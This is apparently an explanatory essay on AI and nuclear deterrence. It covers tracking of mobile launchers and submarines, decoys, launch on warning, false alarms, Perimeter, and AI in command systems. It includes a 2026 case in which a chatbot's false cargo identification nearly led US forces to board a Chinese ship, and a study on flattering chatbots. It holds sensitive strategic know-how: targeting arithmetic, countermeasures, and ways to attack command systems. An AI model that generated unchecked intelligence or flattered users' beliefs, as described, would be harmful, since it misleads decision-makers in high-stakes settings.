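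The list of known cases is misleading. An air strike is hard to hide, but a plan that a government quietly dropped may stay secret for decades. American archives are unusually open, so the list contains many American fears and relatively few Soviet or Chinese ones. After Hiroshima, for example, Stalin faced a real American breakthrough and responded by speeding up his own bomb programme. The list also omits countries that gave up a weapon because they expected an attack, which would be the best evidence that threats work, and breakthroughs that nobody foresaw. Analysts were surprised by the date of the Soviet test, the fuel in China's bomb and the scale of Iraq's programme before 1991, so it is not safe to assume that states generally exaggerate their rivals' progress.

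### What the strikes achieved

Reiter concluded that preventive attacks on weapons programmes "generally fail", according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The record supports a slightly weaker claim. The raids on Norway delayed a programme that would not have produced a bomb in time anyway, and the attack on Osirak bought time but led to a larger secret effort. The raid on Syria destroyed a reactor that Syria had needed foreign help to build and could not easily replace. Iran, by contrast, has its own engineers and many sites, and it can move its uranium, which is not possible with a reactor.

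Iraq's nuclear programme did end for good, but not because of the 1981 raid. Farley's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* credits the 1991 war with effectively ending it. Bombing was only part of the reason, because it missed important facilities. Over the following years, UN inspectors found and dismantled much of what remained. They had powers that Iraq was forced to accept after its defeat, and Iran has accepted nothing similar.

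## Can AI find and destroy hidden nuclear forces?

Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive a first strike mainly because the attacker does not know where they are. AI might remove some of this protection, because it can search far more satellite pictures and sound recordings than human analysts can. But an attacker who spots a possible launcher must still confirm what it is and track it until a weapon arrives, while doing the same for every other launcher and submarine. AI helps with some of these steps much more than with others.

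| Step | What AI could improve | What else limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | Picking out faint signals from noise | Whether a sensor is close enough, and whether light, radar or sound can reach the target |
| Classify it | Telling a launcher from a lorry | Decoys and camouflage |
| Track it without a break | Combining reports from many sensors | The number of satellites, drones and underwater microphones |
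| Hit it in time | Passing the location on faster | The speed of the weapon |
| Hit every target at once | Planning the attack | The number of weapons, and any failure at an earlier step |

### A program that is right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 vehicles, and a program examines pictures of them all. The program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers (its sensitivity) and dismisses 99 per cent of the other vehicles (its specificity). It therefore flags 99 launchers and 999 of the 99,900 other vehicles. Only 9 per cent of these roughly 1,100 vehicles are launchers. An attacker who aimed one warhead at each flagged vehicle would use more than 60 per cent of the warheads the United States has deployed, and would still miss one launcher.

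A second check by an equally good sensor that makes different mistakes would leave about 98 launchers and only ten other vehicles. Repeated checks remove false alarms quickly, but each one also loses a few launchers. Even with a single check, the chance of recognising all 100 launchers is only 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require a sensitivity of about 99.9 per cent. Two sensors may also make the same mistakes, because a long lorry under a tarpaulin can look like a launcher to both a camera and a radar.

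Coalition forces had this problem in their unsuccessful hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991. Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 launchers. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* later concluded that most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, tanker lorries or other objects that looked like launchers on the sensors. Pilots saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases. Better recognition software might have prevented many of the false reports, but it would have helped less with the missed launchers, because their crews drove off soon after firing.

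### Following a launcher until the weapon arrives

AI is more likely to help an attacker find and destroy mobile launchers than submarines. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that the United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers can also train a program to recognise them. Such a program could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search or bombard.

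The earlier barrage example, in which a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, illustrates the possible gain. The attacker must cover everywhere the launcher could have gone since the last sighting, including during the missile's flight.

| Age of the last sighting when the missile is fired | Warheads needed if the flight takes 30 minutes | Warheads needed if it takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
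| 1 hour | 144 | 87 |
| 10 minutes | 28 | 7 |
| Under observation at that moment | 16 | 2 |

More recent sightings, which AI could help to provide, reduce the number of warheads needed for the attack from 144 to 16. Reducing it to two requires a faster weapon. Pimpale suggests submarine-launched missiles on a flattened path, which could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. An aircraft or missile that received new sightings during its flight might need only one warhead, but the defender could shoot down the aircraft or jam the signal. The defender could also drive its launchers faster. Doubling their speed would quadruple every figure in the table, though Winter-Levy pointed out that it would also cause more accidents.

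Continuous tracking requires enough sensors of the right kind. An initial analysis in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) suggested that night and cloud create crucial gaps in the tracking of mobile missiles. Radar works in both, but a radar satellite in low orbit soon passes out of range, so another must take over. In the 2021 doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated groups of radar satellites and modelled attacks on two nuclear-armed countries, one as strong as the attacker and one weaker. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total.

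MacDonald nevertheless thought that radar satellites were unlikely to endanger mobile missiles, because the defender could use countermeasures that were cheap or already available. According to Lalwani, these include putting netting over roads and building vehicles that look and move like launchers. In a crisis, the defender could also destroy satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage, though this would be highly provocative.

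Lieber and Press rated the attacker's chances higher in their 2017 article. They studied North Korea and found that radar satellites and drones could watch most of its roads. But China is about 80 times as large as North Korea, and most of its territory is too far inland for drones to observe from outside its airspace. Their result therefore applies more to small nuclear powers than to China or Russia.

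Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was a more recent test. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel combined intelligence, covert operations and conventional forces to significantly reduce Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. Israel did much better than the coalition did in 1991, but Iran still fired hundreds of missiles over 12 days. Israel also had command of the air over much of Iran, which no attacker could expect over Russia or China. Partial success like this is very valuable in a conventional war, but an attacker that missed some of a nuclear rival's launchers might lose several cities.

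### Listening for submarines

The United States is relying on its submarines to stay hidden for decades. *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (Cote, 2019) put the expected cost of the next class of US missile submarines at about $128 billion, and noted that critics questioned the investment because better sensors might make submarines harder to hide.

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mainly search for submarines by listening. Low-frequency sound travels a long way under water, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that the distances at which submarines can hear one another appear to be shrinking despite better sonar and signal processing, because submarines have become so quiet. Nuclear-powered submarines occasionally collide because neither has detected the other. Better software can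 recognise fainter sounds, but accepting them as possible submarines also produces more false alarms.

If submarines could be anywhere in 30 million square kilometres of ocean, and an underwater microphone could hear one from five kilometres away, covering the whole area would take about 380,000 microphones. If AI doubled the range to ten kilometres, about 95,000 would be enough. If quieter submarines instead cut it to 2.5 kilometres, the searcher would need about 1.5 million. The searcher would also have to power the microphones, collect their data without revealing where they are, and replace any the enemy removed.

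Stefanick says American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to hear, so they mostly stay in smaller areas near home, such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea. Aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines can protect them there. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain in these waters than off a distant enemy's coast. Stefanick therefore expects technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and thinks they are likely to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

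His argument is strongest for a long crisis or war, in which the defender has time to find and drive away anything hunting its submarines. An attacker planning a surprise strike might need to track those submarines for only a few hours, but it would first have to get its own submarines or drones close to all of them undetected.

Pimpale proposes finding submarines from space instead. Under certain conditions, radar satellites can detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites could also use lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light. He writes that lidar at some frequencies can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, if the weather is clear.

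Water quickly weakens light, however. In very clear ocean water, a lidar pulse might lose half its strength every 30 metres. After travelling 200 metres down and 200 metres back up, it would have about one ten-thousandth of its strength left. In murky coastal water, it might lose half every five metres, in which case no satellite could detect what came back. Lidar would therefore work badly in shallow seas such as the Yellow Sea, where China is believed to operate some of its submarines. A submarine can also weaken its wake by going slower or deeper.

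Even Pimpale thinks satellites would reveal submarines only occasionally, and that underwater drones would have to follow them in between. He expects AI to make the drones more autonomous. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. AI might help engineers design better batteries, but a drone keeping up with a nuclear-powered submarine for weeks would still need a great deal of energy.

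### When the United States could track Soviet submarines

Submarines have been vulnerable before. Long and Green found that the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War than people commonly acknowledge. Winter-Levy, drawing on their work, dated this advantage to parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter and to change how it used them. But the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

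A rival can therefore fall behind for years, even on a matter as important as the survival of its nuclear forces. The Soviet Union eventually responded by building quieter submarines and keeping them in protected waters. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them with. According to Stefanick, it had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. China has meanwhile become a second possible opponent.

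An attacker would have to destroy all, or nearly all, of the submarines at sea. If a country has five on patrol and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all five is $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all five, the attacker would need about a 99 per cent chance against each. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. In the earlier leakage example, a defence with 200 interceptors would let about 60 of those warheads through.

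The 59 per cent chance of catching all five submarines applies only if the chance of finding each one is independent of the others. If a new sensor reveals either every submarine or none, the chance of catching all five is 90 per cent. But the attacker also has to recognise every launcher. If its chance of doing that is 37 per cent and its chance of catching every submarine is 59 per cent, its chance of doing both is only 22 per cent, even if no weapon misses. Britain is more exposed than Russia because it has no launchers and normally keeps only one of its missile submarines on patrol.

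### Drones against parked bombers

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 is the clearest recent case of a successful strike on a nuclear power's forces. But the bombers were parked in the open and easy to find, so the attack provides little evidence about whether AI could find a submarine or a launcher in a forest.

The operation does show a way around the limit set by weapon speed, because drones smuggled close to the airfields gave the aircraft almost no time to take off. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst who priced a single drone at $500 and a bomber at tens of millions of dollars, and adds that the operation used Russian telecommunications. An attacker could in principle hide drones near mobile-launcher garrisons too. Getting enough of them near every garrison without discovery would be much harder, and drones on land could not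 attack submarines at sea.

Russia had long warned that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it did not carry out the threat when Ukraine attacked them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility of an attacker counting on such restraint and using conventional weapons against nuclear forces. Ukraine's success might encourage attackers to expect restraint. But Ukraine could not have followed its attack with a nuclear strike, and Russia kept most of its deterrent. Russia might respond very differently if the United States began destroying its launchers.

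### Using AI to hide

According to Lalwani, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that states could use AI to improve military deception enough to offset a rival's gains from using AI to find their forces. For instance, a defender could train a program to recognise launchers, then adjust its decoys until the program mistook them for real ones. It could also use AI to plan unpredictable routes that avoid satellites.

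Suppose the defender adds 900 decoys that no sensor can tell from its 100 real launchers. An attacker aiming two warheads at each would need 2,000 warheads instead of 200, which is more than the United States has deployed. Even if the attacker's program never again mistook an ordinary lorry for a launcher, it still couldn't rule out the decoys. At sea, the defender can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. It can also feed false data to the attacker's sensors in peacetime, so that the attacker's program learns to identify targets incorrectly.

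A convincing decoy has to move at the right speed, have the right support vehicles and produce the right radio traffic. A rival who watches a garrison for months may notice which vehicles never go in for maintenance, and spies may also reveal the deception. Decoys can cause alarm in a crisis too. If 1,000 apparent launchers leave their garrisons, the rival may think the country is preparing to attack.

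The defender doesn't have to fool its rival every time. Lalwani imagined advisers telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had overcome every countermeasure, including ones that nobody had discovered. A few unexplained past mistakes might be enough to make him doubt it.

Geist also argues that some of these search problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. A weaker but more defensible claim is that, as with missile-defence decoys, software cannot find what its sensors do not record. The hider's best protection is therefore to leave no traces.

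### What a large lead in AI might change

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is out of reach today, but he thinks the main obstacle is money. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford satellites to find the launchers, drones to follow the submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop the surviving missiles. In one of his examples, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost less than building one.

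The spending figures he gives for two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, offer less support for a tenfold cut. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending and administration for 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes mainly on production and launches. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall to between about a third and a half of their current level. To cut total costs tenfold, it would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the remaining costs.

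Pimpale replies, in effect, that components would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The rest mostly pays for design and testing, spread over a small number of units. This argument works well for specialised electronics, but less well for fuel, metal and factory work.

Even a threefold cut in cost could bring MacDonald's radar satellites down to around $100 billion, which the United States could afford. But cheaper satellites would still have to see through nets and decoys, which the defender can make without advanced AI. Pimpale is more convincing about silos and submarines, where a country that falls behind might have to spend more on each new weapon than its rival spends on finding or destroying it. Decoys are cheap enough that the attacker's costs might have to fall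 much further.

How quickly AI improves matters as much as how good it becomes. If AI produces a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, it could open what Winter-Levy calls a window of vulnerability. Defenders can put up nets and build simple decoys within months, but a new class of submarine takes well over a decade.

He also distinguishes between advances a rival can see and those it cannot. Satellites, interceptors and large numbers of underwater sensors take years to build and are hard to hide. But the United States might secretly develop a program that finds launchers in data it already has, and China might not know that its missiles had become easier to find. Such a program would be limited to what existing sensors can detect. It could therefore endanger mobile launchers, which satellites already photograph, but would be much less dangerous to submarines, because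 there may be little useful data on them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, goes much further. He claims that superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), who report this claim in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that this would be easy. Nuclear weapons rely largely on old technology and are not connected to networks that an enemy could hack, and even superintelligence could not make a submarine's engine noise travel better through seawater. They also expect threatened states to protect their arsenals or adopt very dangerous measures, such as systems that would launch automatically. A state could even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

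Aschenbrenner's plan would also be hard to carry out, because someone would have to build billions of drones, get them to their targets and keep them there until the attack. A very fast advance in AI could shorten the design work to days, but building and moving the drones would take longer and give the enemy a chance to notice.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, considers what a large American lead in AI would mean for different countries. The post argues that a disarming strike alone would remain too uncertain, but that one combined with missile defence might work. China would probably remain safe because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent would mainly give it time. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most exposed. The post gives few calculations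 to support this ranking, but the ranking fits the examples above, in which an attacker's chances fall quickly as the number and variety of targets grow.

Armed forces would also need time to trust a new system. Winter-Levy argues that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance. This is true of the whole attack, but a navy could practise tracking submarines in peacetime and check its results when the submarines returned to port. Years of success would make an attack look more promising, but wouldn't show whether the tracking would still work once the enemy expected war and used countermeasures it had kept secret.

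### What Chinese military researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 *The New York Times* published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers. Its correspondent Chris Buckley, who also interviewed experts and former American officials, found widespread concern that AI could help the United States detect, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the best-known claim in the review, made by two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, that AI could help cut American nuclear decision-making time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

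Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* describes the 90-second decision as one of the researchers' scenarios, so it is not a measurement of any American system. A faster decision would matter most against a moving target. Under the assumptions of the barrage example, the United States would need 64 warheads if it kept a launcher under observation, took 30 minutes to decide and fired a missile with a 30-minute flight. If it decided in 90 seconds, it would need about 18.

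This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit to a country planning a first strike. Its leaders could decide to attack days in advance and leave only the final choice of aim points until the last moment. Fifteen to 30 minutes is closer to the time a president might have to respond to an incoming attack, so the claim has more to do with decisions in a crisis than with finding missiles.

Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said that China fears the United States could quickly strike any weapon that came out of hiding or began to move, according to World Journal's *中620枚核彈頭難保？*. This would be a serious problem for mobile launchers, which have to leave their shelters to disperse. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said that China has to consider whether the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation.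 A partial defence becomes dangerous when it is combined with such reconnaissance and strikes.

The review documents these fears, but as La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) points out, it doesn't show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and it contains no official statement from Beijing. The researchers may also know little about secret American systems, and some may have reason to stress the danger, as the Soviet defence industry did with SDI. Still, 100 studies with similar concerns are better evidence of what Chinese specialists think than a few speeches would be.

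Beliefs of this kind can affect policy even if they are wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risks countries take in using AI in the nuclear domain depend on their beliefs about technological progress as well as on the progress itself. China had other reasons for its build-up, but fear of American AI gives it one more reason to disperse its forces. In July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. Its Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help missiles get past defences. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the *Times* reported that fear of American AI could make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

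## Warning time, command systems and AI in crisis decisions

A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to launch them on warning. This is much cheaper than building submarines, but it leaves a leader little time to judge whether an alarm is real.

How sure the leader needs to be depends on what waiting would cost. Let $M$ be the harm from launching on a false alarm, which would start a nuclear war. Let $L$ be the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real and destroys the missiles. Launching is the better choice only if the chance $p$ that the attack is real meets the condition

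$$p > \frac{M}{M+L}$$

Suppose $M$ is 100. A leader with many warheads safely at sea might put $L$ at 5, and should launch only if he is more than 95 per cent sure that the attack is real. A leader who would lose nearly all his retaliation might put $L$ at 100, and would launch if he were more than 50 per cent sure. If a rival learns to destroy more of a leader's missiles, that leader will act on weaker evidence, even though his own sensors are no worse.

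### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

A country under attack by intercontinental missiles has about half an hour to detect them, decide what to do and launch its own missiles.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker's missiles leave their silos |
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust |
| 2–5 | Duty officers check the sensors and judge whether the attack is real |
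| 5–8 | Commanders reach the leader and explain the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars see the warheads, or fail to see any |
| 23 | Last moment for an order to launch |
| 23–28 | Crews receive the order, check that it is authentic and fire |
| 30 | The warheads land |

*Approximate times for a missile with a 30-minute flight; real procedures differ and are partly secret.*

On this timetable the leader has 15 minutes at most, and only eight if he waits for the radars. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, so the deadline for ordering a launch would pass before the leader had heard of the attack.

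Launch on warning can save a large force. In the earlier example of 300 silos, a country that waited out an attack by 600 warheads would have about 12 missiles left. If it fired in time, about 255 missiles would work, and the attacker would hit mostly empty silos. An attacker who expects this has little reason to aim at the silos, so the policy may deter a first strike without being carried out. A country that keeps most of its warheads at sea gains much less from it.

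But nobody can call back a ballistic missile. If the alarm is false, launching starts the war that the policy was supposed to prevent.

### Why most alarms are false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Let $p$ now be the chance of an attack in a given period, $d$ the chance that the system detects a real one, and $f$ the chance that it raises a false alarm when there is none. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

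$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and a false alarm reaches the leader once every ten years on average. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

| Situation | Chance of attack | Chance of false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
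| The same year, if a second sensor must agree | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| A week of severe crisis | 2% | 0.2% | 91% |
| A week that only looks like a severe crisis | 0.1% | 0.2% | 34% |

*The second sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks, and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100.*

The same alarm can therefore mean very different things. In the severe crisis, a leader with safe submarines should still not launch when the alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real, while one who expects to lose everything would. In the last row, the leader wrongly believes he is in the severe crisis, so he puts the probability that the alarm is real at 91 per cent when it is 34 per cent. False alarms are also likely to be more common in a crisis, because both sides are moving forces and testing equipment.

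Requiring a second sensor to confirm a warning helps a great deal, provided the two do not fail together. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. The error was in the computers that displayed the warnings, so every screen showed the same attack. Officers then checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty chip made the displays show random numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines before officers found the cause.

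### The Soviet war scare of 1983

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began RYaN, a worldwide search for signs of it, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad had to report how many lights were on in government buildings at night, whether blood banks were collecting more than usual and where senior officials were.

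RYaN also included a computer model. A 1990 review for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes a program that weighed about 40,000 military, economic and political factors. It set American power at 100 and calculated a Soviet score. A score of 60 or more counted as reasonably safe, and one below 40 as dangerously inferior. In 1984 the score was reportedly 45.

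The model measured relative strength, so a falling score could not show that Washington intended to attack. The search for signs had a different flaw, because Moscow treated its officers' reports as evidence of danger even if the officers did not believe in it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe in the danger but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them.

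Events in 1983 made these fears worse. In March, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. The United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared these could reach Moscow in less than ten minutes, although the Americans said the missiles' range was too short. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

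On 26 September a Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle to the satellite.

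Popular accounts often overstate Petrov's role by saying that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He did not control any missiles, and his superiors would also have looked for confirmation from the radars. But if he had reported an attack, they would have had only minutes to judge it, at a time when they already suspected that one was coming. His first argument also followed Bayes' rule, since a warning of five missiles was far more likely to come from a fault than from a real first strike.

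From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new message formats and periods of radio silence. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and reportedly loaded nuclear bombs on them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the activity but recommended against raising the American alert level.

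How close this came to war is still disputed. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". American intelligence had concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and the historian Simon Miles later argued, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, that Moscow knew Able Archer was an exercise. There is good evidence of an unusual alert among Soviet air units, but much less that the Politburo expected an attack that week or considered striking first. Perroots's restraint mattered in either case, because a matching American alert would have given Soviet officers real preparations to report.

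### Perimeter and the automation of retaliation

Soviet leaders also feared that a quick strike on Moscow might kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. Their answer was Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which went on duty in 1985. According to later accounts by Soviet officers and engineers, it worked in stages:

1. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and shock waves of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
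3. The system checked whether its communication links with the high command still worked.
4. If it had detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew could fire special rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the system was only partly automatic, because a person still had to act at the end. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

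Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if he died. In the formula above, this might reduce $L$ from 100 to 5 and raise the certainty he needed to launch from 50 to 95 per cent. For similar reasons, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

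An accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications failure could look like a decapitating strike and meet the conditions for activating the Soviet system. The bunker crew would have very little information and strong reasons to believe that the country had been attacked. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not have deterred an American government that did not know about it.

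An aggressor could also automate a nuclear threat meant to stop another country from defending an ally. Such a threat is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would bring retaliation, but the target may take it more seriously if a computer will carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of Parliament and the general public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. When the threat was automated, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

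A survey can show which of two threats sounds more convincing, but its participants do not face a real attack or have allies, generals and intelligence reports to consult. They also had to accept that the system existed. A real government would ask whether Russia had given up control or kept a hidden off switch. Russia could hardly prove it had given up control without revealing how the system worked, which would help an enemy disable it. An automated threat is also as dangerous to the country that makes it as to its opponent, because a sensor fault could start a war even after the opponent had given in.

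### Where AI enters the command system

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people and systems that detect an attack, decide how to respond and transmit the orders. AI could influence a launch decision without having the power to launch. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep that power.

| Function | What AI might do | How it could fail |
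|---|---|---|
| Warning | Separate missile launches from other heat and radar signals | Conditions it has never met produce a confident mistake |
| Intelligence | Combine pictures, intercepted messages and reports | It invents a connection between unrelated facts |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets and revise plans quickly | Leaders see only the options it generates |
| Advice | Summarise a crisis and suggest responses | The answer depends on the wording of the question, or on chance |

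Governments disclose little about how far they have brought AI into nuclear command systems. In March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported that an internal memo "hinted" at the use of Anthropic's AI in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. That use could be anything from maintenance paperwork to war planning, so the report does not establish that AI plays a part in launch decisions.

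Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, weakens the usual safeguard of human review. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that flattering chatbots can give users false confidence in their existing beliefs. Neither experiment involved warning officers, who train for years to doubt their sensors, but intelligence analysts do work much closer to what the participants did.

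Suppose analysts use AI to draft 10,000 reports a year, of which 1 per cent contain a serious error. Careful reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors let 10 through. If they come to trust the program and catch only 20 per cent, 80 get through. If the program also lets the office produce three times as many reports with the same error rate, 240 get through.

Bad training data can make a warning program unreliable before anyone uses it. No country has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the program on missile tests and simulations. A program trained before September 1983 would have had no examples of the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm. An enemy might also stage launches in peacetime to train the program to treat part of a real attack as harmless.

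### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly caused a confrontation between American forces and a Chinese ship. An intelligence report had circulated in the US military claiming that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The original account is CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

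The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which retells CNN's findings, the analyst gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest, along with secret intercepts and public sources. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Service members were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials checked the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

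CNN based this on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. One called the report "entirely false" and another said that it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product. A former official told CNN that the government's own tools were mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

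Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, and says that the incident could have led to human extinction. He relies on CNN's reporting for what happened. For that to happen, the boarding would have had to lead to a fight, the fight to a wider war and the war to a nuclear exchange. CNN's sources described a planned boarding, not an alert of nuclear forces, and China might have responded with only a diplomatic protest.

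The episode is better evidence of how an error can spread. The second use of AI made a chatbot's guess look like an ordinary intelligence report, so the officers who received it had no obvious reason to doubt it. Others caught the mistake by checking the underlying information, as American officers had done in 1979. There was time to check because a ship moves slowly, but a president deciding whether to launch on warning would not have that time.

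Similar mistakes may become more common. One of CNN's sources said that AI had produced false information elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and some officials said that its rapid adoption was putting analysts under pressure to work faster. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan to give the Pentagon's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. Different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for checking the results. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the danger arises when speed takes priority over verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

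### Attacking the command system

An enemy could also prevent retaliation without touching a single missile. Wohlstetter's list of hurdles included receiving the decision to retaliate, and a force that never receives an order is as useless as one the enemy has destroyed. A cyber attack might

- blind the warning sensors, or make them show an attack that is not happening;
- stop the leader from reaching his commanders;
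- block launch orders, or make crews doubt that they are genuine;
- damage the software that the missiles or their launch centres need.

A single equipment fault can disrupt communication with many nuclear weapons at once. In October 2010, a fault cut normal communication between an American base in Wyoming and 50 missiles, more than a tenth of the country's land-based nuclear missiles, for most of an hour. Nobody had attacked the system, and the Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles by other means.

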